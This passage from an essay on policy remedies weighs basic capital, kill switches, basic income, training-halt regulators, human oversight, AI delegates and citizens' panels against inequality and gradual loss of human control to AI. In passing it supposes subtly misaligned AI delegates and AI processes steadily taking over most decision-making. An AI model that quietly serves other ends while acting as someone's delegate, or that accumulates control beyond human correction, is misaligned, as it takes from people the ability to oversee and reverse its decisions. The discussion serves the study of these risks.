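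*Basic capital* avoids this by giving the shares directly to citizens. One risk is that they will sell them. In 1992 Russia began giving citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold their vouchers cheaply, and much of Russian industry ended up with a small group of businessmen. A government could forbid people to sell their shares, as Trammell and Ho suggest it might, but ownership would still be scattered. The managers whom Berle and Means studied had little to fear from thousands of small shareholders, and managers under basic capital would have even less to fear from millions. Basic capital is therefore a good remedy for unequal wealth, but a weak one for universal loss unless citizens can combine their votes.

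Workers can stop production by going on strike. If robots did all the work, *kill switches* would let citizens stop some of the robots instead. Trammell and Ho say this proposal might sound cartoonish, and they include it to show how far control could go. It is the only plan of the six that directly restores the influence people had because others needed their cooperation, so it could reduce both inequality and universal loss.

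It would also be dangerous, because a hacker who took over the switches could shut down hospitals. Citizens might hesitate to stop the machines that supplied their food, and owners would have a strong reason to build new equipment in countries that did not require switches. A safer version might let a large group of citizens pause a company's expansion without cutting off anything people needed to live.

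### Depending on a state that needs nobody

Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution could leave people dependent on a state that no longer needs their taxes. This warning applies to most of these plans, because they depend on a government keeping its promises.

Refusing a basic income would give people no leverage. If Ana and millions of others turned down payments funded by taxes on data centres, they would only save the government money.

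Trammell and Ho think this view may be too fatalistic, since nearly every developed country already makes large payments to elderly, disabled and destitute people. But those governments still need other citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, so the payments are weaker evidence about a society in which almost nobody works.

Doing without a basic income would not solve the problem either, because if AI had already replaced Ana, she would depend on charity or her family. The warning is therefore better understood as advice about how to design a basic income. If half of her income came from her own shares and half from the state, a hostile minister could not cut off all of it with one decision. Courts and local governments could also stop the national government from cutting payments, as long as it obeyed them.

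When a remedy is adopted may matter more than how it is designed. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that states extended education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Trammell and Ho add that living in cities and learning to read helped workers organise strikes. People won many of their rights while they could withhold labour or military service that others needed. People today would have a better chance of securing a legal right to capital or income now than after governments stop needing them.

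### Few hands or many

Giving everyone a share of control could make it harder to prevent a universal loss. Suppose a slowdown works only if every leading developer joins, and each independently has a 90% chance of joining. The chance that all of them join is 73% with three developers and 12% with twenty. This is why Davidson expects concentrated power to make agreement easier.

But the three developers might instead agree to slow down just enough to stay in control of their AI, and then use it to keep everyone else out. Concentrating power this way would reduce the risk that everyone loses, but it would increase inequality early on and might make it permanent. In McKeown's terms, it could turn a pure injustice into an avoidable one, because someone could then remedy it. Although those in power would be easier to blame, the public would be less able to make them act.

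The conflict is less severe if the power to stop AI is separate from the power to use it. A regulator could have the right to halt any company's training without owning data centres itself. Twenty companies could remain in business under it, and it would not need to persuade them all to stop. Its officials could still abuse this power by halting one company to help another, so courts or a legislature would need to be able to overrule them. The accord of 2026 is voluntary, so it gives nobody the power to halt training.

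Such a regulator would work only within its own country. Other countries could adopt the same design by treaty, but each would have to let outsiders inspect its most valuable technology.

### Protecting human decisions directly

Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions. According to Buddeberg, real oversight requires a person who understands the system's proposal, knows how the system works, can weigh the moral and legal issues, and has enough time to do so. A doctor who signs a refusal in 1.2 seconds fails at least the last of these conditions. Genuine oversight protects human control but doesn't necessarily make it more equal. If the overseers are employees whom the owner can dismiss, the owner keeps most of the power.

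A ban on AI systems owning property would similarly block one route to universal loss, in which AI systems gradually come to own most of the economy. But it would leave all the property with its present human owners, so it would do nothing for workers. Combining the ban with basic capital would address both problems better than either measure alone.

They also suggest taxing AI revenue and spending some of the money on keeping people involved in important work. A government might pay for human judges, teachers and journalists even if AI could do their jobs more cheaply. This would reduce early inequality by keeping people in paid jobs. It would also preserve the skills people would need if they ever had to correct or replace an AI system. Output would be lower, however, which might put the country at a disadvantage against rivals.

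Another possible remedy is the AI delegate proposed by Kulveit and colleagues, which would faithfully pursue a person's interests and keep up with other AI systems. A tenant's delegate could read every clause of a lease and bargain with the landlord's delegate in seconds. Delegates might help at both stages if everyone had equally good ones. If landlords could afford much better delegates than tenants, the early inequality would grow. And if the delegates were subtly misaligned, people would lose control by relying on them.

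Citizens' panels like those Browne favours avoid this weakness if their members can get information from more than one source. Random selection would give a cleaner the same chance of a seat as a company director, so panels could spread influence more equally in the early stage. They could help prevent a universal loss only if regulators had to follow their decisions, or at least answer them publicly. Panels are also slow, so they are better suited to deciding which powers people should never hand over than to supervising an AI day to day.

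Whichever remedies a country chose, it would need to know how much control people still had. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the fraction of major company decisions that AI mainly makes, how much money AI spends without supervision, and how complex new laws are. Governments could use these measures to trigger stricter rules automatically.

The invented country shows why early triggers would matter. If AI processes there took fifteen years to go from 20% of control to 95%, they would gain five percentage points a year and reach half after six years, after which people could not change the rules. If it took four years to pass and enforce a law, the legislature would have to start within two years, when AI processes held only 30% of control and the owners still had a little over half.
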